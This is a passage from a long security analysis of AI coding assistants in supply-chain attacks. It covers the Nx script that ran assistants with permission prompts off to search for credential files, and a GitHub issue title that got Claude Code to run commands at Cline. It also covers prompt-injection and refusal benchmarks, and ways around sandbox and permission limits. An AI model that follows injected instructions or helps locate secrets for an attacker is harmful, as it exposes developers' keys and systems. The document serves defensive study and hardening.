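A much more damaging attack on Trivy followed in March, and it did not depend on AI assistants. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) attributes it to ALTERED SPIDER, a criminal group that replaced the code in a Trivy component used in many companies' build pipelines. The new code installed a conventional credential stealer that searched for cloud keys, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Within hours, attackers were using stolen credentials in victims' cloud systems. As a fallback, the program stored stolen data in the victims'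 own GitHub accounts, as the Nx script had done. No published evidence shows that the same people were behind the extension. But a capable group with access to thousands of developers' systems chose to search them with ordinary code, which suggests that AI assistants had not become the obvious choice for such searches.

### The Cline release

The attacker at Cline got in through a workflow in which Claude Code, an AI tool, read the titles of public reports on GitHub. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the company introduced this workflow on 21 December 2025 and let Claude run commands in it. The workflow had few permissions and could not publish software, but it shared temporary storage with the job that published Cline's software. An attacker who got Claude to run a command could therefore tamper with that job and reach its publishing tokens.

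Adnan Khan, the researcher who had spotted Nx's flawed workflow, reported the problem privately on 1 January 2026. Cline did not act until Khan made the flaw public on 9 February. It then removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but deleted the wrong npm token. Staff checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the exposed token still worked. On 17 February, someone used it to publish a new version of Cline's command-line program.

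Cline describes how an attacker could have obtained the token but doesn't name anyone who did. Michael Bargury's *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* reports that another bug hunter found Khan's test of the flaw before Khan had published it, and used the test to take Cline's credentials. This account is plausible. If it is correct, this would be the only one of the four incidents in which an AI tool demonstrably followed an attacker's instructions that it had read in outside content.

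The unauthorized version was available for about eight hours. Its only addition was an instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. Cline compared the files with those of the previous release and found the program identical, which anyone with both packages can confirm. The company concluded that the release had delivered no malicious code and that nobody had accessed users' data. The security blog grith.ai was more concerned that an agent with full system access had been installed on people's machines without their consent. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes the blog's estimate of 4,000 downloads. The title equates downloads with developers' machines, but automated systems also download packages, so the number of affected developers was probably lower.

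The Cline attack did little direct harm, but it relied more on the AI tool than the Nx attack did, since the Nx script could take tokens without one. The attacker at Cline needed Claude to run a stranger's command, and could have used the resulting token to deliver a program like QUIETVAULT as easily as OpenClaw. Cline called the arrangement "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning the ability to run commands on its server.

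### AI cases in CrowdStrike's February report that worked differently

The Global Threat Report describes several other attacks involving AI, most of which did not require the victim's AI tool to follow an attacker's instructions.

LAMEHUG, the Russian spying program, is the most similar to QUIETVAULT because it also carried prompts written in advance. The group that CrowdStrike calls FANCY BEAR sent it to Ukrainian government targets in mid-2025. The program submitted its prompts to a Qwen coding model hosted by Hugging Face, a company that provides access to AI models over the internet. The victim therefore didn't need to have an AI tool, but the program depended on a connection to an outside service, which could fail or attract attention.

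CrowdStrike's analysts regarded LAMEHUG as an experiment. It had no way of staying on a machine for long, and its operators used simple prompts with settings that make a model's answers predictable. An attacker who wants the same commands every time could write them into the program, but the analysts suggested that leaving them out may have helped LAMEHUG avoid security software that examines a program's code.

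Langflow is a platform for building AI agents with little programming. From April 2025, attackers exploited a flaw that let them run their own code through it. They stole credentials and installed malware, and the operators of the Cerber ransomware distributed hundreds of ransom notes. The attacks required no prompts, and the same kind of flaw in accounting software would have been just as useful to the attackers.

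In the third quarter of 2025, someone published a fake version of a connector that lets AI agents send email through Postmark, a service used by companies. The fake connector sent the emails but also forwarded them to an address the attacker controlled. An agent using it could follow its owner's instructions and still leak every message it sent, so a model's ability to recognize malicious requests would not have helped.

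The phishing email with hidden text is the only one of these cases in which the attacker wrote instructions for an AI system on the victim's side. The instructions were meant only to confuse a filter, not to make it search for anything or run commands. CrowdStrike mentions "one reported case" but doesn't identify the target or establish whether the email evaded the filter, which is too little detail to include it with the four incidents in the table.

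### What the August 2026 report adds

CrowdStrike's Threat Hunting Report covers July 2025 to June 2026, a period that includes the Nx attack, but it does not mention the attack or the 90 customers. The omission is a little surprising because this edition has a wider scope. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) notes that previous editions counted only intrusions in which a person was actively typing commands, while this one also includes automated attacks such as malicious packages.

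The report's main new supply chain case involving AI software is the compromise of Mastra, a framework for building AI applications. In June 2026, a North Korean group, STARDUST CHOLLIMA, contacted a Mastra employee through LinkedIn and got the employee to click a malicious link during a video call. This gave the group access to Mastra's publishing system, and it added a malicious dependency to at least 131 packages, which delivered malware to people who installed them. CrowdStrike does not report that the malware used AI assistants. The attack targeted developers of AI software, but it would have worked the same way against any other popular framework.

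CrowdStrike's announcement again goes further than the report, referring to "131 trusted Mastra AI frameworks" where the report describes 131 packages belonging to one framework.

Other attackers wanted to use the models themselves. In May 2026, someone with a stolen cloud key gained administrator rights in a company's account, completed the form needed to unlock its AI models, and sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the provider's limits took effect. The requests varied so much in length and model that CrowdStrike thinks the attacker was passing on requests from paying customers. This practice, known as LLMjacking, leaves the victim with the bill, which is the only sense in which these prompts were malicious.

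The trade also gives thieves a use for the credentials that attacks like Nx expose. In late 2025, CrowdStrike leaked credentials on GitHub as a test, and one thief tried to use them to run a Claude model in seven of a cloud provider's regions.

North Korean attackers also used an AI-focused code editor against cryptocurrency companies in January and February 2026. They sent developers projects with hidden commands, which the editor ran automatically when the developers opened them. The editor's ordinary terminal or task runner ran the commands without needing an AI model to process them.

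The only sign of attackers changing an AI assistant's settings is the entry "Modify AI Agent Configuration" in a chart of techniques that CrowdStrike observed. The chart uses categories from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks that involve AI. An attacker could use this technique to make an assistant load malicious instructions every time it starts. The report gives no example, victim or count for it. The chart also lists "Generate Malicious Commands" and "Local AI Agent", which would describe the Nx attack well, so it may partly reflect the same event as the finding about more than 90 organizations.

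Several of the report's figures could be mistaken for an update to that number.

| Figure in the August report | What it counts |
|---|---|
| At least 131 | Packages of one AI framework with a malicious dependency |
| Nearly 200,000 | Requests one attacker sent to AI models |
| 16% | The share of observed ATLAS techniques that involved gaining access to a model |
| 2.5 times | Detection leads triggered by AI agents, relative to those triggered by humans |
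| More than 80 | Victims of suspected attacks through a flaw in web software |

The last incident is closest in form to the February figure, although it had nothing to do with AI tools. In December 2025, OverWatch responded to signs of attacks at more than 80 victims in the four days after researchers disclosed React2Shell, a flaw in software for building websites. This shows that 80 or 90 affected organizations is a normal result for a company of CrowdStrike's size when one widely used piece of software becomes dangerous, and that the number reflects the software's popularity more than the attacker's method.

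The figure of 2.5 times is harder to interpret. A lead is activity that might deserve a closer look. OverWatch gets more than 14 million leads a day and sends customers about 36,000 notifications a year, or roughly one for every 140,000 leads. An increase in leads from AI agents could therefore come largely from employees whose ordinary use of assistants resembles an intruder's behaviour. The report and CrowdStrike's press announcement also describe the figure differently. The report uses it for the current rate of leads, while the announcement says they "grew at 2.5x the rate".

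### Why incident reports cannot give a rate

These four incidents, which occurred within about eight months, give little idea of how often attackers do this, because each became public for reasons unrelated to its size. The Amazon hacker wanted attention and spoke to a journalist. Khan published the flaw at Cline, and the Nx attacker left the stolen data publicly accessible. Anyone could inspect the Trivy extension. An attacker who used a less popular package and sent the results to a private server might leave nothing for outsiders to find.

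Failures are especially easy to miss because the user may never see an assistant refuse a request that malware sent in the background. The Nx attack was an exception because its script uploaded the replies. Successful searches can also go unnoticed, since an investigator who has already found a stolen token may have no reason to look for a prompt.

On the other hand, new kinds of attack attract more coverage. A prompt that failed to delete anything brought Amazon worldwide coverage, partly because it was a new kind of attack on a famous company. An ordinary program that steals the same files as an AI-assisted attack is less likely to make the news, so people who rely on headlines could easily overestimate the share of attacks that use AI assistants.

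In October 2025, AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) addressed a researcher's demonstration that instructions hidden in a file could lead Amazon's assistants to run some commands without asking the user. The user had to have a chat open and direct the assistant to the malicious file. This was a real weakness, but a researcher's test is evidence that an attack is possible and does not add to the number of victims.

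Counting entries in public databases would count some incidents more than once. The failed attack on Amazon Q has separate entries from AWS, INCIBE and the OECD, and the Trivy extension has entries in both NVD and OSV. Companies that keep their own counts also change their methods, so their totals may not be comparable from year to year. CrowdStrike reported a 27% rise in intrusions one year and a 4% rise the next, when it began to include automated attacks. It does not say whether it recalculated the earlier total to include them. If it did not, the number of intrusions under the old definition may have fallen.

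The figures also count different things. CrowdStrike's 90 are customers that ran malicious code, the 4,000 in the Cline incident are downloads, and the OECD's million are apparently installations over the extension's lifetime. Researchers would need to count the machines on which an assistant did what the attacker asked to measure how often attackers succeed in using AI tools. Such a count exists for only one of these four incidents, the Nx attack.

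## Experiments on whether coding assistants carry out malicious instructions

In a test from September 2026, recent Claude models working as coding assistants refused between 84% and 91% of openly malicious requests. In the Nx attack a year earlier, Claude refused about a quarter of the time. A current assistant would very likely refuse the attacker's first prompt, which asked for cryptocurrency wallets and keys. It would probably still carry out the last one, which asked for configuration files, because developers make similar requests in their normal work.

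The September test covers requests that reach the assistant as if the user had typed them, as the Nx prompts did. In other experiments, researchers hide the instructions in files, web pages or tool output that the assistant reads while working for its real user. The success rates of these attacks range from below 1% to above 90%, depending largely on how persistent and well prepared the attacker is.

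### Malicious requests that appear to come from the user

The test closest to the Nx attack appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on its tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave four models the standard tools of Claude Code and sent each model 122 requests, repeating every request ten times. Half broke the company's rules, such as requests for malware or for software to monitor people without their consent. The other half were sensitive but allowed, such as requests to run a program that maps a network.

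| Claude model | Malicious requests refused | Permitted requests helped with |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% |
| Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% |

Mythos 5.1 failed to refuse in about 59 of its 610 malicious runs. Anthropic gives only the overall rate, so these failures could come from six requests that the model accepted every time or from many that it accepted occasionally. The difference matters because an attacker who sends the same prompt to thousands of machines gains far more from wording that always works than from wording that works occasionally.

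The gaps between the models are small for a test of this size. Opus 5 trails Mythos 5.1 by the equivalent of about four of the 61 malicious requests. Anthropic tested the models without the additional safeguards it may apply in its products, so users of those products may see more refusals than the table shows.

In another test, Anthropic gave the models 112 harmful tasks to carry out on a computer, through its screen or its command line. Some involved surveillance and unauthorized data collection, which is closer to what the Nx attacker wanted. Opus 5 refused 93.8% of the 112 tasks and Mythos 5.1 refused 85.7%, whereas in Claude Code Mythos 5.1 had the higher refusal rate. A company therefore can't assume that a model's refusal rate on one kind of work will hold for others.

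Three weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared and helped with permitted security tasks at the highest rate.

Outside researchers have tested direct requests on a larger scale, though without a coding assistant. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) covers 7,826 harmful aims and four families of automated attack, with three other models checking each apparent success. Most attacks failed against both Claude models. Disguising a request in a fixed way almost never worked, and most successes came from attacks that adapted over repeated attempts. The Nx attacker, who revised the prompt twice, could have adapted it this way by hand.

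Refusals were much rarer in 2024. That year, Chen and colleagues tested 11 models with a set of prompts called RMCBench. The models refused 28.71% of the prompts, according to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of 13 such sets. The rate was 40.36% when the prompt described the malicious code in words and 11.52% when it supplied existing code to work from. Better training probably explains some of the rise since then, but the prompts have changed too.

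Young (2026) warns in *Code as a Weapon* against comparing refusal rates from different sets of prompts, because many sets mix requests for working malware with requests for knowledge that a person would still have to apply. Of the 6,675 prompts Young sorted, 4,748 were requests for code and 1,923 were requests for knowledge. The Nx prompts were requests only for a search and fit neither group well, so even a very large collection of malicious-code prompts may reveal little about them.

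### What counts as a refusal

Researchers often detect refusals by searching for phrases, which can confuse a refusal with a technical fault. In one of its tests, *RedCodeAgent* (2025), a study in which one AI agent attacks others, counts a reply as a refusal if it contains wording such as "I apologize" or "no permission", and as a successful attack otherwise. If an assistant tried to search a folder and reported that it had no permission to open it, that would count as a refusal. A useless reply without any of the listed phrases would count as a successful attack. For a different set of prompts, the study uses a model as the judge and counts even incomplete malicious code as a success.

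*Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of AI agents for security work, uses a stricter rule for identifying refusals. A reply counts only if it contains a phrase of apology, inability or policy and no tool call, or if the model's provider reported blocking the content. The study still describes its phrase detector as a rough method. One of its two benchmarks counts refused attempts as failures, so a model can look less skilled at hacking because it declined to try.

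A refusal and a technical failure have the same immediate result for the victim, but an attacker can fix a wrong folder or a short time limit and has less control over how a model responds to a request. The most useful measure for an attack like the one on Nx would be how often the assistant listed sensitive files, with refusals and technical failures counted separately, but the tests of malicious requests described here measure something broader.

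### Why a request to list files is hard to refuse

Requests for the locations of configuration files are usually harmless. A developer new to a project needs to know where its settings are. Someone moving to a new laptop may want a list of files to copy, and a security team may search for stored passwords to remove them. An assistant that refused all these requests would fail at work people bought it to do.

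The model's input also doesn't identify who sent the prompt. The Nx script sent the same kind of text that the developer would have. There may be indirect clues, such as a search of the whole home folder that starts from inside a downloaded package. But developers also start assistants from their own scripts, and an unusual starting folder is weak evidence of an attack.

The Nx script carried out the theft itself, so a model that judged only its own actions would have found nothing worse than a search and a saved list. Amazon Q's warning about the list shows that a model can reason about the next step, but Amazon Q was responding to the penetration-test prompt, which had suspicious wording.

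The main reason for caution about the 90% refusal rate is that a model could score perfectly on both halves of Anthropic's test and still give the Nx attacker a list of configuration files. The permitted half, where the model earns credit for helping, includes network reconnaissance and analyzing penetration test results. A request for a list of configuration files is milder than either and would presumably belong in the same half.

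Guo and colleagues' 2024 RedCode study tested 19 models inside coding agents. The agents rejected risky requests less often when they were written in ordinary language than when they were written as code, as *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* notes. The agents also rejected risky operations on the computer itself more often than requests involving faulty code. The Nx prompts were in ordinary language but asked for a search of the computer, so the first finding suggests that agents would be less likely to refuse them, and the second suggests that they would be more likely to.

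It is harder for a model to decide whether to refuse a request when the user claims to be authorized, as the Nx attacker did in their second prompt. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims it could not verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did, even though Mythos 5.1 refused more of the malicious requests in Claude Code. Real penetration testers often cannot prove their authorization to a model either, so a model that rejected every such claim would be of little use to them.

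An assistant can also ask what a request is for. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 tended to raise concerns about a user's purpose earlier than Sonnet 4.6 did, for instance by asking about it before starting work. The Nx script used an unattended mode in which nobody would have answered, so a question could have stopped the search as effectively as a refusal. A real developer would have needed only a few seconds to answer. But the penetration-test prompt already included an explanation, which a model might have accepted without asking.

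### The cost of refusing legitimate work

Developers can make AI models refuse more malicious requests, but the models usually then refuse more legitimate ones too. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also wrongly refused more permitted ones. Opus 5.5 changed in the opposite direction on both measures. *Claude Code*, a set of notes on an earlier Anthropic system card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview refused 96.72% of malicious requests but helped with only 92.75% of permitted ones. Mythos 5 later refused about six percentage points fewer malicious requests and helped with about six points more of the permitted ones, though the comparison is rough because Anthropic has since updated the test.

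The tradeoff between refusing malicious requests and helping with permitted ones isn't fixed. In the September test, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests at the same rate, but Mythos 5 helped with more of the permitted ones, apparently because it was better at telling the two apart. That ability helps only when a request contains some sign of its purpose, and the last Nx prompt contained very little.

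Even a low rate of mistaken refusals can also affect many legitimate requests for each malicious one, because malicious requests are presumably rare. If one in 10,000 sensitive requests were malicious, Mythos 5.1, at its rates in the test, would fail to help with about 160 legitimate requests for every malicious one it received, and would still accept about a tenth of the malicious ones. The one in 10,000 is only an assumption, and ordinary programming questions should cause far fewer mistaken refusals than the sensitive ones in the test. But a developer would still have reason to hesitate to train a model to refuse file searches, which are much more common than network reconnaissance and much less often part of an attack.

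### Instructions hidden in what the assistant reads

Experiments with hidden instructions are better evidence about attacks like the one on Cline than about the Nx attack. *Your AI, My Shell* (2025) tested two AI code editors, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, with 314 attack payloads. The researchers ran Cursor in five development scenarios based on public software projects. Attack success rates reached 84.1%. In one scenario, 89% of the payloads led the editor to run a command, and most of those commands did what the attacker wanted.

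2026 models have far lower figures on a fixed set of attacks. Gray Swan, which tests the security of AI models, built a benchmark from public competitions in which people tried to make AI agents do something harmful, such as leak private data. Anthropic's September card reports results for 1,804 of these attacks in 37 scenarios, which cover coding, other tools and operating a computer. Single attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time. With 15 attempts, the attacker's chance of at least one success was 1.0% overall and 0.3% in the coding scenarios. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best result among other developers' models, at 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most other models were between 24% and 53%.

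Anthropic points out that a fixed benchmark can make a model look more resistant to attack than it is, because real attackers change their methods when something fails. Anthropic therefore also used an attack program from Gray Swan that improves with practice. The program had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, the same ones Gray Swan had trained it on. A newer version trained for longer and on more varied attacks.

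| Test | Measure | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | Chance of a success within 15 attempts | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| Earlier trained attacker | Share of attempts that succeeded | 2.7% | 9.3% |
| Stronger trained attacker | Share of attempts that succeeded | 90.9% | 56.9% |
| Stronger attacker, with probes on | Share of attempts that succeeded | 18.2% | 12.8% |

The probes in the last row inspect what the assistant's tools return, such as the contents of a file, before the model acts on it. They cut the stronger attacker's success rate by more than three-quarters for both models, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios against Fable 5.1 and in all 40 against Opus 5. Those scenario counts matter most when an attacker can keep trying against a single company. The share of attempts that succeed is a better measure of the risk from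 a poisoned package that gets one attempt on each of many machines.

Anthropic calls the stronger attacker a stress test and argues that real attackers don't know their target's setup and risk being caught each time they try. That is fair, but anyone can install Claude Code and practise attacks on it in private. An attacker would still have to guess what the victim's project looked like and what they had asked for, so the true risk is probably well below 57% for a model without probes and well above the benchmark's 0.1%.

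Much of Fable 5.1's weakness came from another safeguard. When Anthropic's filter for dangerous cybersecurity requests blocks one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead, so a company that chooses Fable 5.1 can still depend on the older model. Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of the requests in the stronger test. Every successful attack came through its answers, and none came through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the rest, because the filter may have diverted the most aggressive attacks.

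The probes would not have inspected the Nx prompts, because those prompts did not arrive through a tool. Auto mode adds a check on the assistant's actions. In Anthropic's test of 110 browser scenarios, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded with auto mode on, compared with 2.6% of attempts without safeguards. The check could in principle detect a suspicious file search regardless of who requested it, but a script like the one in the Nx attack could start Claude Code in the mode that skips approval.

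The *Exploit Brief* from the AI Now Institute, an independent policy research group, describes a working attack on Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI while the tools were searching software for security flaws. Hidden instructions caused unauthorized code to run with several models, including Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The demonstration shows that the attack is possible with fairly recent models, but not how often it would work.

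### Changing models and developers' own tests

Results like these go out of date within months, sometimes because the test changes while the model stays the same. When Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack had succeeded in 129 browser scenarios and that 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark gave a 2.0% success rate. By September the figure for the same model was 4.8%, but the benchmark had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and some answers came from fallback models for the first time. The browser result held up in September when auto mode was on, but in coding the stronger attacker beat Opus 5 in nine attempts out of ten.

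Newer models aren't always more resistant. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, Mowshowitz noted "some backsliding on prompt injections" and suspected that Anthropic had removed some training because it encouraged dishonesty. Opus 4.8 later answered in place of Fable 5.1. Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5, in September, and the models in its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), in November.

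Anthropic ran most of its tests itself and has an interest in good results. The opening summary of its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) mentions that the model resists prompt injection better than Opus 5, but not that it refuses fewer malicious requests. Anthropic did publish the lower refusal rate in the system card, along with the 90.9% success rate against Opus 5.

Honest mistakes may be as large a problem. VentureBeat pointed to Anthropic's disclosure that, under time pressure, it had used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the systems for evaluating that same model. Outside testers also make errors. Gray Swan found that some runs in earlier system cards had used a model's extended reasoning despite being labeled as not using it, and Anthropic corrected the September results.

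Most of the detailed figures here are for Claude. Gemini refused less often than Claude in the Nx attack, so Claude's 90% is a poor guide to how Google's assistants would respond to a malicious request. McCarty's 2025 experiment used the Nx attacker's own prompts. Repeating it with the current versions of all three assistants, on more than one computer, would give a more direct answer.

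## Measures for organizations that deploy AI assistants

Controls on how a company installs packages would have protected it best against the Nx attack. If npm had not run the install script, the attacker would not have obtained the GitHub and npm tokens or the AI assistants' lists of files. Restrictions on the assistants could at most have stopped them from searching for files, and the script would still have taken the tokens.

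### What CrowdStrike recommends

CrowdStrike's Global Threat Report makes seven recommendations near its end, none of which mentions Nx. The one on AI advises companies to monitor how employees use AI tools, control access to them and classify data so that sensitive material does not leak. Its advice on prompt injection is about "homegrown AI workloads", meaning AI applications a company builds for itself, so it doesn't cover Claude Code on a developer's laptop. A separate recommendation on software supply chains is more relevant to the Nx attack. It lists hardened developer environments, code signing, dependency checks and package scans, but doesn't explain how to do any of them.

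The analysts also warn that attackers may compromise trusted AI agents and turn them into "malicious insiders", and that companies' limited view of their AI systems makes this risk worse. The insider comparison partly fits the Nx attack, because the assistants used an employee's access on someone else's behalf, but the install script had the same access before any assistant started. The warning about visibility has more support, since most of the major organizations that Wiz contacted did not know about their exposure. However, they had mainly missed activity on GitHub.

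Some of the advice also promotes CrowdStrike's products. The recommendation to combine security records from different systems names two types of product, XDR and next-generation SIEM, and CrowdStrike's catalogue a few pages later offers both. CrowdStrike's OverWatch provides the recommended threat hunting, and its Falcon AI Detection and Response monitors employees' use of AI. A company can follow other advice, such as giving programs' accounts as few permissions as possible, without buying anything from CrowdStrike. Recommending what it sells doesn't make CrowdStrike's advice wrong, and its sensors did find affected customers, but the chapter gives no evidence of how well any of the seven recommendations works.

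### Stopping the script or only the search

The table below shows the likely effect of specific measures on the Nx attack. These effects are inferences from the published code, because nobody has tested the measures against the attack in a controlled trial.

| Measure | Theft of GitHub and npm tokens | Search by an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Block install scripts | Stopped | Stopped |
| Wait at least a day before installing a new release | Stopped | Stopped |
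| Reject releases that lack their usual proof of origin | Stopped | Stopped |
| Install packages in a container that holds no tokens | Stopped | Limited to the container's files |
| Forbid assistants to skip permission prompts | Not stopped | Probably stopped, until the attacker adapted |
| Sandbox only the assistant | Not stopped | Depends on which folders it can read |
| Filter outside content for hidden instructions | Not stopped | Not stopped |

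A company with little time should start with the first two, which take a software update and one line of configuration.

### Blocking install scripts

Version 12 of npm skips unapproved install scripts and lists the affected packages at the end of the installation. According to npm, an approval covers only the version the developer reviewed, by default. A project that had approved an earlier Nx release would therefore not have run the install script in a new, malicious release. Developers can undo much of this protection by approving a package for all future versions or by approving all pending scripts with a single command.

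The Nx Console extension fetched Nx through npx, an npm command that downloads a package and runs it. Version 12 of npm requires explicit permission for install scripts even when npx runs them, and blocking those scripts would have stopped this attack as written. But the extension then ran Nx itself to get its version number. If the attacker had put the malicious code in Nx's main program, Nx Console users would have run it anyway, and other developers would have run it the next time they used Nx. Future attackers could use this method to get around a block on install scripts.

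Before npm version 12, a package fetched directly from a Git repository could run code during installation even if the user had turned install scripts off, according to GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026). Version 12 refuses such packages by default.

Version 12 of npm creates extra work for projects that use packages which have to compile code during installation. GitHub notes that it also blocks compilation that npm used to start automatically for packages with no install script, and Robert expects this to break some automated builds. Someone then has to review the blocked packages and decide which to trust. A developer under pressure may approve them all to get the build working, though it is unclear how common that is.

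pnpm, an alternative to npm, began blocking install scripts in January 2025, according to Robert, seven months before the Nx attack. That would not have protected a pnpm user who had Nx Console, because the extension called npm's own command.

### Waiting before installing new releases

Companies can also refuse to install any release until it has been public for a minimum time. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) estimates that a 12-hour delay would have blocked the spread of the Nx attack entirely. Two supporting packages stayed on npm for almost 12 hours, so that delay would have been only just long enough for them, and a full day would have been safer.

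npm has offered a delay since February 2026, too late for the Nx attack, and JFrog's *ARTIFACTORY* notes that it stays off until the user sets a number of days. pnpm has enforced 24 hours by default since April 2026, according to Robert. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, now waits three days, as GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* explains.

The evidence for delays comes from reviews of known attacks. In *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense*, daniakash judged that a seven-day delay would probably have blocked 11 incidents in a sample and shortened the exposure in two more, but cautioned that this was not a controlled study. GitHub cites a review of 21 incidents, which may be the same sample. If so, the delay would have blocked only slightly more than half. A seven-day delay would not have stopped attackers who stayed hidden for months, as in the SolarWinds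 compromise.

In *On dependency cooldowns*, insanitybit (2025) agrees that waiting to install new releases is easy but doubts that it solves the problem of malicious packages. One difficulty is that somebody has to install a release first. A user reported the malicious Nx versions two hours after they appeared, and would not have done so if every user had been waiting. Automated scanners can examine a package before anyone installs it, so some malicious releases would still be discovered. But Datadog expects patient attackers to write code that stays dormant until the waiting period is over.

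Delays can also hold back urgent repairs. Dependabot exempts security updates from its three-day delay, and a developer can override npm's setting for a single installation. Datadog found that half of the organizations it studied had used at least one dependency within a day of its release, so many would notice a delay. Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (2026) argues that most developers have little reason to install anything so new and that a week's wait causes them very little trouble. Semgrep sells tools for this kind of security, but a delay is free, so it has little commercial interest in this advice.

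### Checking where a package came from

A company could reject every package without provenance, the signed record that the malicious Nx releases lacked, but it would lose access to every package whose maintainers don't supply that record. It could instead reject a release only when earlier releases of the same package had provenance and the new one doesn't, which would have caught the malicious Nx releases. Strumpflohner reports that Nx and its editor extension now check provenance whenever they run the latest version.

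Nx also stopped using npm tokens to publish. Its build pipeline now proves its identity to npm directly, an arrangement called trusted publishing, and a maintainer must approve each release with two-factor authentication. The approval is probably the more important change. The attacker had run a malicious script inside Nx's own publishing workflow, and with trusted publishing alone, the same attack might have produced malicious releases with valid provenance.

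npm is about to restrict publishing tokens for other maintainers too. Around January 2027, GitHub expects to stop tokens that bypass two-factor authentication from publishing packages directly. A release uploaded with such a token will become public only after a person approves it with two-factor authentication. The token stolen from Nx worked without two-factor authentication, so this rule would have stopped the attacker at the registry. Companies that only use packages will benefit without doing anything. Maintainers who want fully automatic releases will have to switch to trusted publishing, which, as Robert points out, works only with the large build platforms.

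### Forbidding assistants to skip permission prompts

The Nx script started each assistant with its permission prompts turned off. Administrators can now forbid this in Claude Code through managed settings, which override users' own settings and command-line options. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) describes a similar control for Copilot.

The ban needs other settings alongside it, because a script could leave the prompts on and use a different command-line option to approve particular commands in advance. The sample policy in Anthropic's *Managed settings* prevents this by making Claude Code ignore any permission rule that does not come from the administrator.

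Claude could still have searched for the files, because Anthropic lets Claude Code run read-only commands without asking for approval in every mode. Claude would have needed approval to save the list in the temporary folder, where the Nx script expected it, and nobody was there to approve it. An attacker could get around this by telling Claude to print the list, since the Nx script already collected whatever the assistants printed.

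Administrators can also stop Claude from reading outside its working directory, which is normally the folder where it starts. A comparable limit made some of Gemini's searches fail in the Nx attack. But whoever starts the assistant chooses that folder, so a malicious script could get around the limit by starting it in the developer's home folder. A rule that blocks access to specific folders, such as the one that holds SSH keys, works wherever the assistant starts.

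Gemini CLI has an equivalent ban, but a program can get around it if the company keeps its policy only in a file on each machine. Google's *Gemini CLI for the enterprise* explains that an environment variable can direct the assistant to a different settings file. Google suggests a wrapper script that resets the variable whenever someone types "gemini". That would restrain an employee, but malware could start the real program directly. The controls described in Google's *Enterprise Admin Controls* are a better defence because administrators set them in Google's online console and users cannot override them locally. None of these settings applies to Kiro CLI, the successor to Amazon Q's assistant, so companies that use it have to check its controls separately.

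Administrators should also confirm that the policy is in force. If a company sends Claude Code one policy from Anthropic's servers and stores another in a file on the machine, the program by default follows the server's policy and ignores most of the file without a warning. Adding the ban only to the file might therefore have no effect. The command "/status" shows which source Claude Code is using.

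A ban on the unrestricted mode prevents developers from leaving a long task to run without any checks, although they can still use auto mode if the company permits it. Those who return to manual approval will see more prompts, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that the more prompts people see, the less carefully they read them. A reasonable compromise is to allow the unrestricted mode only in isolated containers, where Anthropic recommends using it.

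### Sandboxes and containers

A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a program can reach, whatever commands it runs. Claude Code has one for shell commands, but somebody has to turn it on. Anthropic says the sandbox's default settings stop commands from changing files outside the project folder but let them read almost every file on the computer. An assistant in this sandbox could still have found a developer's SSH keys unless the administrator had blocked the folder containing them.

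Several other defaults favour convenience. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it, unless the administrator has set it to stop. Claude can also ask to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* explains that the assistant's built-in functions for reading and writing files run outside the sandbox, so they need their own permission rules.

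AI agents need limits on network access as well as on file access. Anthropic's *Claude Code sandboxing* argues that an agent with free network access could send SSH keys to an attacker. Anthropic also warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let stolen data out. The Nx attacker used GitHub this way, and companies that keep their code there can hardly block it.

The larger problem is that the malicious script ran outside the assistant. Google Cloud recommends sandboxing tools for developers' environments, which can confine the installer as well as the assistant. If a developer runs npm and the assistant together in a container (an isolated environment with its own files), a malicious package can reach only what is in the container, not SSH keys and wallets elsewhere on the laptop. But the developer will probably want a GitHub token in the container to upload code, and the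 script could take that.

Administrators can force Gemini CLI to run its tools in a container. Google's sample policy also allows only shell commands that list, display or search files. Those commands would have been enough for the Nx attacker's search, so most of the policy's protection comes from the container.

Sandboxes take effort to maintain. Docker, a common program for running containers, does not work in Claude Code's sandbox, and other tools need exceptions that each weaken the sandbox slightly. Gemini's failed searches in the Nx attack are the only field evidence of how much sandboxes reduce theft.

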